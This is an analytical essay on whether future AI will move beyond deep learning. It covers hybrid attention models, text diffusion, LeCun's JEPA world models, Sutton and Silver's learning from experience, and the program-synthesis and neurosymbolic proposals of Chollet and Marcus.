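In full attention, every token produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, the layer compares its query with the keys of all earlier tokens and takes a weighted sum of their values, with more weight on the closer matches. The layer must therefore keep every earlier key and value in memory, in a store called the KV cache that grows with the text. A recurrent or linear-attention layer instead keeps one table of fixed size and updates it at each token. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, use this rule, a variant of one called Gated DeltaNet:

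S_t = S_(t−1) × α_t × (I − 2β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ

output = S_t q_t

S is the table, I is the identity matrix (which leaves a table unchanged), and q, k and v are the query, key and value. The update has three steps:

1. The layer fades the whole table by a factor α between 0 and 1.
2. It reduces, erases or reverses what it had stored under the new key, depending on β.
3. It adds the new value under that key.

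Suppose the table holds 3 under some key, the new value is 5, and fading is negligible. With β at 0.5, the layer erases the old 3, and a query matching the key returns 5. With β close to 1, the layer changes the 3 to nearly −3 before adding anything. A layer that can reverse a stored sign can track whether a switch is on or off as a text describes each flip. Transformers handle this kind of task, called state tracking, poorly.

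The fixed table saves a great deal of memory. In the comparison by Merrill and colleagues, one such layer needs about 1 MiB, while a common form of full attention needs 128 MiB for a text of 32,000 tokens. But the layer forgets information when a text contains more than the table can hold. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* that if a text contains N unrelated facts of b bits each, the table can hold B bits, and Nb is larger than B, the layer loses at least a fraction 1 − B/(Nb) of the information about a fact chosen at random. For example, with a table of 1,000 bits and 500 facts of 8 bits each, the layer loses at least three quarters of that information.

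The same researchers tested this on tiny models with at most about a million parameters. A model with only a fixed table got 99.4% of exact lookups wrong when it had to remember 128 facts. Adding one layer of full attention eliminated the errors. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the second model had more memory in total, but the layer is meant to provide that extra memory.

Hybrid attention models therefore use full attention in some layers and linear attention in the rest. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) writes a layer's output as m × (full attention) + (1 − m) × (linear attention), where m is 1 for layers that keep full attention and 0 for the others. The main design choice is how many layers keep full attention. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) finds that the ratio of linear to full layers hardly affects ordinary text prediction, but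 that recall improves with more full attention. It recommends three to six linear layers for each full one.

### What the hybrids have gained

In one of the cleaner comparisons at a useful size, Merrill and colleagues took Olmo 3, an open transformer with about 7 billion parameters, and replaced three quarters of its attention layers with recurrent ones. The hybrid reached the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens, and the same prediction error on web text with 35% fewer. It later scored 85.0 on a long-context test with texts of 64,000 tokens, against 70.9 for Olmo 3, but it also used a newer method for handling long texts. When both models used the older method, the scores were 76.9 and 70.9, so the newer method accounts for more than half of the gain. The hybrid was slightly worse at code after its first stage of training but caught up after the second.

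Zhang, Lin and colleagues at Moonshot (2025) report a second comparison in *Kimi Linear*, for which they trained a hybrid with 48 billion parameters and a full-attention model on the same recipe. They report that the hybrid did better on every task they evaluated, used up to 75% less cache, and generated text up to six times faster with a million tokens of context. The 75% reduction follows almost directly from the design, since about three layers in four no longer keep a growing cache.

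Developers then used the idea in much larger models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, has 397 billion parameters. Its smaller predecessor, Qwen3-Next, had performed worse than an older, smaller Qwen model, though Qwen3-Next was trained on less than half as much text. Benjamin Marie (2026) recalls in *Qwen3.5* that this left open whether such designs could scale. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) claims that its 550-billion-parameter hybrid has five times the output speed of other leading open models at equal accuracy. Chen and colleagues read Kimi K3's published configuration as having 69 linear layers and 24 full-attention layers. Of the 140 architectures they counted from July 2023 to May 2026, 61 were hybrids, and the median hybrid used full attention in one layer out of six.

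The trend is not universal. K2-Horizon stayed with the established transformer. DeepSeek-V4.1 makes attention itself more efficient by compressing earlier text, attending to only part of it, and reusing the results across layers, according to *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026). The Chinese company MiniMax tried a linear-attention hybrid in its M1 model but dropped it for M2, according to Lynskey in *Beyond Standard LLMs*. There are also theoretical doubts about how much linear layers add. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) shows that, on a task of applying functions one after another, even a vast number of additional linear layers adds little to what the full-attention layers can do. But Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid can solve some problems related to running code that neither kind of layer can solve alone. The two results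 are compatible because they concern different tasks and Merrill's layers include the sign reversal that simpler linear attention lacks.

All these examples are published models. The public doesn't know what attention layers OpenAI or Anthropic use in their strongest systems, and Moonshot says its K3 trails the best proprietary models.

### Text diffusion

Diffusion language models change a different part of the system, the order in which it generates text. An ordinary LLM is autoregressive, meaning it produces one token, adds it to the text, and runs again to produce the next. A typical text-diffusion model starts with a whole block of blanks or random tokens. It predicts all of them at once, keeps the predictions it is most confident in, and repeats until the block is complete. It can use words on both sides of a gap, and if it fills in several tokens per step, it needs fewer runs than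 an autoregressive model would for the same text.

Diffusion language models are attractive because they can generate text faster. Generating one token at a time leaves much of a chip idle while it fetches the model's weights from memory. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) presents a diffusion model that avoids part of this delay. It offers a better trade-off between speed and ability than earlier text-diffusion models, and runs faster than every model in Google's ordinary Gemma 4 family. But claims about speed need care. *Fast and Fluent Diffusion Language Models via Convolutional Decoding and Rejective Fine-tuning* (2025) points out that some earlier comparisons gave the diffusion model 1,024 steps for a block of 1,024 tokens and treated this as equal to ordinary generation. For a 200-token answer, an ordinary model needs only 200 steps, so the diffusion model is about five times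 slower. Most diffusion models lose a good deal of quality when they use far fewer steps.

So far, developers have combined diffusion with left-to-right generation more than they have replaced one with the other. Google made DiffusionGemma by further training an ordinary Gemma 4 model. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) describes a single model that can write left to right, by diffusion, or by drafting a passage in parallel and then checking it. It also cites evidence that diffusion models learn better than left-to-right models when training data is scarce, which could matter more as developers run short of new text. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) leaves open whether diffusion can make models more intelligent as well as faster. It suggests that speed could help indirectly, because reasoning models improve by generating more tokens and a faster model can generate more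 of them in the same time.

### Does absorbing rivals show that deep learning will last?

Recurrent hybrids and text diffusion show that developers can change the layers of a leading model, or the order in which it generates text, without giving up gradient descent. But Gated DeltaNet and text diffusion were already deep-learning methods before anyone combined them with mainstream LLMs, so their success is poor evidence of how evolutionary search, or a brain-inspired learning rule that works without gradients, would fare.

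The argument also becomes impossible to refute if people relabel every successful rival as "deep learning" once a network uses it. Kimi K3 is already a smaller example of this problem. About 74% of its sequence-processing layers are recurrent, yet most people still call it a transformer. There is a case for doing so, because exact recall depends on the remaining attention layers. To make a useful forecast, forecasters have to define beforehand what would count as a move away from deep learning.

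Chen and colleagues made a testable prediction for their narrower claim. Before Alibaba disclosed the design of Qwen3.8-Max, they predicted that full attention would make up less than half of its layers, probably about a quarter. They said that a model with no full attention over the whole text would count against their claim. They also concede that companies may be adopting hybrids because they are cheaper to run, not because they are more capable.

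### What laboratories would do if scaling stopped paying

Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, argues that past paradigms were useful because they let scaling continue after an older method had stopped turning scale into results efficiently. LLMs still seem to improve with scale, so he thinks the leading laboratories don't need a new paradigm and won't risk pursuing one. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories try proposals they already have, until one works and progress resumes from where it left off.

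He expects the transition to be quick because the expensive computing power is already in place. By his account, most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went on scaling up. A laboratory that found a better method in 2030 could give it enormous computing power almost at once. He therefore advises forecasting AI by extending the present trend, even if LLMs themselves can't reach AGI.

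Hybrid attention is a fair test of this account because it was one of the proposals already available. Mamba, a recurrent design, drew wide attention in December 2023, according to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*. Moonshot published its 48-billion-parameter hybrid in October 2025 and a model 58 times larger nine months later. So once a company has a method working at moderate size, scaling it up can take less than a year. But getting from a promising idea to that point took nearly two years, even though the idea needed no new learning rule and could reuse most of the existing recipe. "A few months" looks optimistic for ideas that differ more from current methods.

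The same history contradicts the claim that laboratories won't take risks while scaling still works. Alibaba, NVIDIA and Moonshot all changed their architecture because processing long texts had come to take a lot of compute, and they could limit the risk by testing the design on a smaller model first. Alexander's reasoning applies better to changes that would force a company to discard its training methods and start again. Even for architecture, Merrill and colleagues found no consensus that the benefits of hybrids justified the cost and risk of switching.

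Alexander argues mainly that progress will be steady, which could be true even if the field changed methods. He thinks AGI will probably use deep learning, but he also gives a 25% chance that an advance as revolutionary as deep learning will arrive within about five years, based on a rule of thumb about how long things last. If the proposal that got the field past the wall didn't use gradient descent, his forecast of uninterrupted progress would be right, but the field would have moved away from deep learning. His argument makes a long pause in AI progress less likely, but the likelihood of a departure from deep learning depends on which proposals are available when they are needed. The ones that companies have already tested at scale, such as hybrid attention and text diffusion, are deep learning, and that testing gives them a head start if the wall comes soon.

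## The case for replacing language models but keeping deep learning

Several of the best-known critics of LLMs have spent their careers on neural networks and don't want to abandon them. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, wants networks to learn mainly from video and other sensor data. Richard Sutton, who wrote The Bitter Lesson, and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, want networks to learn from the results of their own actions. Ilya Sutskever and Demis Hassabis also think AI needs new ideas, but they have said less about which ones. If any of them is right, other deep networks trained by gradient descent could replace LLMs as the leading systems by 2036.

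### What LeCun thinks text can't teach

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion at its launch, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers LLMs a dead end. He explained why at length in a September 2026 talk to computer vision researchers, which the Chinese outlet Leiphone (雷峰网) published in edited translation as *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*.

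In the talk, LeCun accepted that AI can write code and win mathematics olympiads, but he complained that it learns slowly. A 17-year-old learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, but companies with billions of hours of recorded driving still can't build a car that drives itself everywhere. He measures intelligence by how fast a system learns a new task and how wide a range of tasks it can learn quickly. By that measure, a high score on a task the system has trained for is little evidence of intelligence.

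He also compared quantities of data. A typical LLM trains on about 30 trillion tokens of two or three bytes each, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. A child's two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, each carrying about one byte per second. Over some 16,000 waking hours in the first four years, that gives:

2,000,000 bytes per second × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A four-year-old has received about as much data as all the public text on the internet, which LeCun takes as proof that text alone can't lead to human-level intelligence. (The translation gives the child 60,000 waking hours, but four years contain only about 35,000 hours, and LeCun's data total matches 16,000.)

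LeCun's comparison of visual data with text is weaker than it looks. Most of what an eye sends repeats what it sent a moment earlier, while text contains conclusions that people took centuries to reach. Children born blind also learn to talk and reason. Even if the comparison holds, it only supports training on video, which LLM developers could do too. To justify replacing LLMs, LeCun also needs to show that predicting the next token or pixel is a bad way to learn from video.

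### How a joint-embedding predictive architecture learns

LeCun argues that predicting images exactly is hopeless. If a camera points at the corner of a room, the next frame depends on whether somebody is about to walk in, and nothing in the current frame reveals that. He proposes instead the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a representation of the missing part of a scene. The representation is a list of numbers that a network calculates from the missing part, and it can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

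Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a model of this kind on more than a million hours of internet video. Training goes as follows:

1. The program cuts a clip into small patches and removes some of them. A network called the encoder turns the remaining patches into representations.
2. A second copy of the encoder processes the complete clip. Its representations of the removed patches are the targets.
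3. Another network, the predictor, receives the representations from step 1 and the positions of the removed patches. It predicts the targets.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the predictor to make the difference smaller.

In symbols, training minimizes:

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here x is the clip with patches missing, y is the complete clip, E is the encoder, Ē is its second copy, P is the predictor, and Δ marks the positions of the missing patches. The double bars with the 1 stand for the sum of the absolute differences.

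This error can be zero even when the representation is useless. If the encoder turned every clip into the number 7, the predictor could always answer 7 correctly, but the representation would be the same for a falling cup and an empty room. Researchers call this collapse. To avoid it, Assran and colleagues set the second copy's weights to a slowly moving average of the encoder's recent weights, instead of training them by gradient descent. In practice, this keeps the targets from shrinking to a constant.

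Newer JEPAs often add a penalty to the error instead:

total error = prediction error + λ × SIGReg(Z)

Z is a batch of representations, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. SIGReg is small when the representations form a bell-shaped cloud with equal spread in every direction. If the representations are all identical, they have no spread, so the penalty is large.

Although the A in JEPA stands for "architecture", JEPA mainly changes the learning method. The encoder and predictor in V-JEPA 2 are transformers, and gradient descent trains both. The new part is what they predict. Scale still helps, too. More video, a larger encoder, longer training and higher resolution together raised the average score on six recognition tests by 4 points, to 88.2%. The team also connected the encoder to an LLM so that the LLM could answer questions about videos. A JEPA could therefore process video for a language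 model without replacing it.

### Planning with little or no reinforcement learning

LeCun wants to use these predictions for planning. Assran and colleagues froze their encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and a record of the arm's movements. The predictor learned which representation tends to follow each movement. To give the robot a task, a person shows it a picture of the desired result. The program uses the predictor to test 800 possible movements, keeps those whose predicted outcomes are closest to the representation of the picture, and samples new movements around them. After ten rounds, the robot makes the chosen movement, looks again and plans the next one.

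Nobody gives the robot a reward or trains it on the particular task. LeCun has for years advised researchers to replace RL with this kind of planning. He thinks RL needs far too many trials, and that a system should use it only when events don't match its predictions, to correct its model of the world or its way of judging outcomes.

Assran and colleagues tested the robot arm in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. The arm moved a cup to its destination in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. With Octo, a model that learns by imitating demonstrations, the success rates were 15% and 10%. Planning one movement took 16 seconds, compared with four minutes for a model that generates video of the possible outcomes.

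However, the robot had a good deal of help. For the full task it received three pictures: the object in its grip, the object near the destination, and the final result. With only one picture, it succeeded in just 25% of trials at gripping the box, which is only part of the full task. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well. They said planning further ahead was difficult because prediction errors add up and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

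*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), from LeCun's group, addresses this problem by stacking several JEPAs, each taking steps twice as long as the one below. In a maze that a simulated four-legged robot must cross, the top level keeps track of the robot's position but not the pose of its legs, which nobody could predict so far ahead. It plans a rough route, and its first predicted state becomes the goal for the level below, so a person doesn't have to supply the intermediate goals. Planning with three levels instead of one raised success from 18% to 73% and used less computation. On a block-pushing task, however, three levels did badly, probably because the recordings were too short to train the top one. In the test on video from real robots, no robot carried out the plans.

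Other results also support this case. *LeWorldModel* (2026) presents a JEPA with only 15 million parameters that can plan up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks, with competitive results. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains one network to predict states and suggest actions. Compared with earlier JEPAs, it raised success rates from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks. It was also competitive with established methods on tasks that involve copying demonstrations, including some on physical robots.

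A planner that looks for the representation closest to its goal also needs distances between representations to reflect differences that matter to the task. Hu, Dubost and Zhong (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, point out that preventing collapse doesn't guarantee this. A representation can contain an important fact that barely affects distance. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) gives an example in which three standard ways of preventing collapse all produce representations that mix tipped cups with upright ones. A robot whose goal is an upright cup might then accept one lying on its side. Hu and colleagues improve planning by making distances match the true state of the scene during training, but this requires knowing the true state, which ordinary internet video doesn't provide.

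JEPA is therefore a promising method for robots, but there is little evidence so far that it can replace LLMs at what they do best. V-JEPA 2's encoder has about a billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, and nobody has shown that a system of this kind can write large programs or prove theorems better than an LLM. The nearest result is a 1.6-billion-parameter model for pictures and language, built by researchers who later joined AMI. LeMagIT reports that it matches the best 2-billion-parameter models at understanding images with 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. A practical drawback, noted in *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), is that a JEPA produces no readable picture of what it predicts, so a person or an ordinary program can't easily check its predictions.

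In January 2025, LeCun predicted that a better kind of system would replace the LLMs of the day at the centre of AI within three to five years. That puts his deadline between 2028 and 2030. For him to be right, JEPAs or something like them would have to go from controlling robot arms to doing most of what LLMs do within about three years.

### Learning from a stream of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, also argue that AI needs a better source of data than text, and they propose the experience an agent gains by acting. They argue that people's writing can't supply discoveries that people haven't made, and that the best of it is running out. An agent's own experience doesn't have these limits, and it becomes more informative as the agent improves. Their main example is AlphaProof, which proves theorems in a formal language. It started from about 100,000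 proofs that people had written, then generated another 100 million by working with a proof checker.

They want future agents to learn over months or years, in one long stream of actions and observations. Most rewards would come from the consequences of an agent's actions. For example, a person could rate a cake recipe after eating the cake, rather than reading the recipe and relying on what they already believe about baking. For a broad goal such as fitness, a network could combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into one reward, and adjust how much each one counts when the user is dissatisfied. The agent would also learn a model of the world, so that it could predict the likely effects of an action before trying it.

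RL already has a method for long delays between an action and its reward, called temporal difference learning. The agent keeps an estimate V of how well things will turn out from each situation. After an action takes it from situation s to situation s′, it corrects the earlier estimate:

new V(s) = V(s) + α × [r + V(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is any reward received along the way, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose a chess program estimates a 50% chance of winning, takes a piece, and raises its estimate to 70%. With α at 0.1 and no reward yet, its estimate for the earlier position rises from 50% to 52%. The 20-point rise also reinforces the move that caused it, long before the game ends. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, from September 2025, Sutton applied the same idea to a founder who might wait ten years for a company to pay off. Each sign of progress raises the founder's expectation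 of success, and that rise rewards the step that led to it.

The two men in effect propose changing the learning method. They write that current technology, with suitable algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation. According to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, they date the start of the new era to AlphaProof in 2024. They call the transition "imminent" but give no probability.

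Sutton went further when he spoke to Patel, arguing that an LLM learns what a person would say in a situation, not what will happen. He said it has no goal in the world, so nothing makes one answer right and another wrong, and it doesn't change when a conversation takes an unexpected turn. He also argued that the world is too large for developers to teach an agent everything in advance, since every job has its own clients and habits. A useful agent must therefore keep learning while it works, and Sutton wants that learning to update its weights.

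He also said that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems it has seen, but doesn't favour solutions that generalise well to new ones. Training a network on something new can also make it forget what it had learned before. If the fix turned out to be a learning rule without gradient descent, Sutton's agent would be a departure from deep learning. But his design doesn't require that departure, because its policy, value estimate and model of the world can all be deep networks, as they already are in several successful RL programs.

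### How much of this can language models already do?

Defenders of LLMs reply that developers are already adding what Sutton says is missing. Patel pointed out that a model trained to solve olympiad problems has a goal, which is to get them right. Coding agents run their programs and see whether the tests pass, which doesn't depend on people's opinions of the code. Silver and Sutton count this kind of feedback as a step towards their "era of experience". K2-Horizon's training, which used search engines and verifiers, is a more recent example.

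Sutton answered that mathematics differs from the physical world. A program can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions, but it has to discover how a material or a customer behaves. His point is fair, and it limits what the olympiad results can show. It also applies to some training environments, because a simulated customer behaves only as another program predicts customers will. Real experience takes longer to collect. Silver and Sutton admit that even a drug designed by AI needs trials that take time.

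Patel also asked why an LLM couldn't be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton cited The Bitter Lesson and suggested that researchers become attached to methods built on human knowledge. The history of Go programs supports him, since AlphaZero used no human games and beat the earlier AlphaGo, which had learned from them. But AlphaProof, the best example in his own paper, began with human proofs. Training on human data first also gives RL some early successes to reinforce, as it did for reasoning models. Go programs don't need this, because an untrained program playing against itself still wins half of its games.

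Another reply is that an assistant built on an LLM can learn on the job, even though the LLM's weights normally stay fixed after training. The model can read a long record of earlier work, and the assistant can save notes for its next session. If it notes that a client hates long emails, it will write a shorter one next time. One contributor to the discussion around *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argues that continual learning can be a property of the whole system, even if the LLM inside it doesn't change. Silver and Sutton's own definition of RL allows for this. They write that adaptation "may happen by any means", and mention adapting to feedback in the context as well as changing the weights.

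Notes work for facts and instructions that can be put into words, but much less well for skills such as judging how hard to grip a wet glass. Somebody also has to decide what to write down and when to reread it. If notes and long contexts are enough for most jobs, there will be little pressure to replace LLMs. If they aren't, a developer could still try to update an LLM's weights every night with what it learned that day. The result would satisfy much of Sutton's demand and would probably still be an LLM.

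### Sutskever and Hassabis

Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, takes a position between the critics and the defenders. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that AI had gone through an age of research from about 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from about 2020 to 2025, and that another age of research was beginning. He thought a hundred times more scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform what AI can do. He expected a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years.

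Sutskever believes that current models generalize much worse than people, but he hasn't published the method that he hopes will fix this. His forecast can't be placed on the scale of changes, because the new idea could be a better form of RL for transformers or something that no longer looks like deep learning. Even an age of research may not displace anything by 2036, since more than half of his range falls after that year.

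Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that he suspected AGI would need one or two more breakthroughs. He still wanted to push scaling as far as possible, because he expected scaled-up versions of current systems to be at least a key part of AGI. On that view, a breakthrough such as better memory or planning would add to the LLM rather than replace it. He therefore agrees with the critics who doubt that scaling is enough, but also with the defenders who expect laboratories to keep their current systems.

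Scott Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten gives one of the few numerical estimates of when a change this large might come. Using Lindy's law, he expects an advance as important as the LLM in about nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. This estimate is based only on how long LLMs have existed, so it isn't evidence about whether JEPA or learning from experience works.

### LeCun and Sutton disagree about reinforcement learning

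LeCun and Sutton both call LLMs a dead end, and both want agents that predict the results of their actions. But they give researchers nearly opposite recommendations, so their views don't support the same forecast.

| | LeCun | Sutton and Silver |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of learning | Video and sensor data, much of it from watching | The agent's own actions and their results |
| What a goal is | A desired state, which the agent plans to reach | Reward collected over a long time |
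| Use of RL | As little as possible | More than today |
| Closest existing system | A robot arm that plans from pictures | AlphaProof |

LeCun and Sutton even disagree about how much babies learn from watching and how much from their own movements. LeCun told the vision researchers that infants under three months can hardly affect the world, so what they learn in that time must come mostly from watching. Sutton told Patel that infants wave their hands and move their eyes to see what happens, and that this is trial and error. Both descriptions are accurate, but they don't settle how much infants learn in each way.

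One experiment from LeCun's side suggests that the choice matters for machines. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a paper by Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero on when a JEPA recovers the true variables behind its input, such as the angles of a robot's joints. They proved that it does so under certain conditions, including data that covers the possible states evenly. When a simulated two-joint arm moved through all its positions, the representation explained about 95% of the variation in the angles. When the data came from an RL program pursuing a goal, the representation never explained more than 50%, because the arm stayed in a narrow range of positions. An agent that only chases reward may therefore learn a poor model of everything else. Sutton would also reward an agent for understanding its surroundings better, which should push it to explore and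 might avoid this problem, but the experiment didn't test such an agent.

A forecast about deep learning and RL has to treat the two proposals separately. Suppose LeCun's approach has a 20% chance of producing the leading systems of 2036, Sutton and Silver's has another 20%, and only one can succeed. The chance that either displaces today's LLMs is then 40%. But only LeCun's approach would end the dependence on RL, so the two add at most 20 percentage points to the chance that the field leaves deep learning or RL. They add nothing to the chance that it leaves both, because the leading systems would still be deep networks in either case.

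## The case for going beyond deep learning

LeCun and Sutton would replace the language model with another deep network. François Chollet, Gary Marcus and Steven Byrnes think deep learning itself lacks something essential. Chollet wants computers to learn by searching for short programs, and Marcus wants to combine networks with explicit rules and logic. Byrnes expects someone to work out how the human cortex learns, and hopes it won't happen soon. None of them expects AI to return to hand-written rules alone, so how far each would move the field from deep learning depends on how much networks would still do.

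### Chollet and the search for programs

Chollet created Keras, a popular software library for deep learning, and the ARC puzzles, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one into the other. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. LeCun's measure is similar, but Chollet's also accounts for what the system had built in or had practised beforehand. If two programs become equally skilled at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

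Deep learning does badly by this standard, because a network usually needs many examples of anything new. Chollet's alternative is program synthesis, in which a computer searches through possible programs until one of them turns every example input into the right output. Suppose the computer can use four operations on a list of numbers: sort it from smallest to largest, reverse it, double every number, or drop the first number. It gets two examples:

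[1, 2, 3] → [6, 4, 2]

[2, 5, 1] → [10, 4, 2]

It tries the shortest programs first.

1. There are 4 programs with one operation, and none of them fits either example.
2. There are 16 programs with two operations. "Reverse, then double" explains the first example but turns the second input into [2, 10, 4]. No program of this length explains both.
3. There are 64 programs with three operations. "Sort, reverse, double" explains both examples, so the search stops.

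The computer has checked at most 84 programs. The one it found turns [4, 1, 7] into [14, 8, 2], and it would also work on a list of a thousand numbers. Two examples were enough because so few short programs exist that one is unlikely to fit both by accident. A network trained from scratch on the same two pairs would have thousands of weights and almost no information to set them.

Searching for the right program is hard because the number of possible programs grows very fast with their length. With 100 operations and ten steps there are 10²⁰ programs, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 3,000 years to check them all. Chollet therefore proposes using a neural network to predict from the examples which operations are likely. If it narrows the choice to five at each step, fewer than 10 million programs remain, which the same computer could check in a hundredth of a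 second. But even if the right operation is among the five 95% of the time, the right operations for all ten steps will be included only about 60% of the time.

### From the 2017 essay to Ndea

Chollet described much of this in *The future of deep learning*, an essay on the Keras blog in May 2017. He expected models to become more like computer programs, with loops, branches and lists alongside network layers. The networks would handle perception and intuition, and the other parts would handle reasoning. Gradient descent can't train such a model as a whole, because there are no small steps between operations such as "sort" and "reverse". He proposed building the overall program with a search that doesn't use gradients, such as artificial evolution, and training the networks inside it with gradient descent. The system would store useful pieces in a shared library, as programmers do, and reuse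 them on new tasks. He called all this completely speculative, and wrote that gradient descent would remain in use.

Chollet's later statements go further. Knoop and Chollet (2024) argued in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that deep learning was not enough to beat ARC, though LLM-based systems have since scored very highly on the early versions. Chollet then left Google and founded Ndea with Knoop. The company plans to combine deep learning and program synthesis, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*. In a later interview, summarized in Summify's *François Chollet*, he presented program synthesis as a new branch of machine learning, with models closer to optimal than those of deep learning, and spoke of a new "learning substrate".

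In the recent version, the system learns a program and uses a network to help find it, whereas in 2017 programs were an addition to networks. If systems like this led the field in 2036, most people would probably call it a departure from deep learning, although someone could object that the search still needed a deep network to be practical.

In 2017 Chollet thought that building networks with loops and other programming constructs would be far more tractable than generating source code directly. So far, though, LLMs with fixed architectures, trained by gradient descent, have learned to write ordinary source code. A current LLM can take the two lists above, write a line of Python and run it to check the answer. This is program synthesis too, but the network's guesses are so good that it hardly has to search. Chollet can fairly reply that the LLM needed trillions of tokens to guess this well,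 which his measure counts against it, and that its guesses may be poor on a problem unlike anything in its training. His approach has the most to offer on such problems, if they turn out to matter.

### What Marcus thinks networks lack

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* that AI needs both networks and symbols. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) says that networks are good at learning but weak at generalizing, and that symbolic systems are the reverse. He considers explicit variables indispensable. In y = x + 2, x can be any number, so anyone who knows the rule can apply it to a number they have never seen. A network trained on numbers below 1,000 may learn something that works only in that range.

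The Tower of Hanoi is one of Marcus's favourite examples of this failure. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Three discs take 7 moves and ten take 1,023, but the same simple rule solves both. Researchers at Apple reported in 2025 that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed once there were enough discs, and Marcus took this as evidence that the models had not really learned the rule. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he also cites a comparison by Duggan, Lorang, Lu and Scheutz, in which a hybrid system used nearly a hundred times less energy than its rival. Marcus acknowledges that the hybrid was built for that purpose, but he would like a general system that works out what each task needs.

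Adding symbolic programs to a neural network can also reduce the training data it needs. Scientific American describes a system by the AI researcher Jiayuan Mao in which a network recognizes the objects in a picture and a symbolic program answers questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She says a network alone would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy. Her hybrid needs 70,000, and it reaches 92% with only 7,000. The hybrid presumably needs less data partly because its designers built knowledge into the symbolic part, and that knowledge would not count in the system's favor under Chollet's measure.

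Putting knowledge into symbols is hard outside such small worlds. Cyc, a project that began in 1984, has collected more than 25 million statements of common sense, such as that people love their children. Many of these have exceptions, and the MIT roboticist Leslie Kaelbling thinks turning common sense into mathematics is almost surely a bad idea. A network can write the symbols instead, but it can make mistakes. When Marcus and Cyc's founder, Doug Lenat, asked GPT-3 to translate a question into Cyc's language, the result looked right at first, but it had the date in the question touching a blue object. GPT-3 is long out of date, but a logic program that receives a false statement from any network will still draw false conclusions from it, even if its reasoning is valid.

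LeCun has called neurosymbolic methods "incompatible" with the way networks learn. One difficulty is that gradient descent has no slope to follow when a statement can only be true or false. Logic tensor networks get around this by letting a statement be, say, 0.7 true, so that a small change in a weight can make it 0.71 true. Such a hybrid could still be deep learning from end to end.

### Do coding agents and proof checkers vindicate him?

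Marcus thinks recent AI systems already support his side of the argument. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he says that advance is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and attributes its success to neurosymbolic design rather than scaling. His evidence is the agent's leaked source code, which includes a 3,167-line file made up largely of if-then rules, with 486 branch points nested up to 12 levels deep. He says the pioneers of symbolic AI would have recognized it. He also counts AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, AlphaFold and OpenAI's Code Interpreter as neurosymbolic, since a model that runs code relies on a symbolic system for part of the work.

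The leaked file is weak evidence for Marcus's explanation, because almost all large software contains if-then rules. A reader who agrees with him pointed out that developers had already surrounded GPT-3 with rules that searched its output for forbidden text. If LLMs had symbolic code around them from the start, such code can't explain why coding agents began to work so much later. Better models are the obvious alternative explanation. One could test this by running an old model inside the new software and a new model with almost no software around it, but Marcus reports neither comparison.

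He has a much better case with AlphaProof. Its network learns from the proof checker's results, so the symbolic part is essential to the training. However, Silver and Sutton use the same system as their main example of learning from experience, and Sutton told Nature that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Both sides can claim AlphaProof because the checker contains only the rules of logic, and the network learns how to find a proof by RL.

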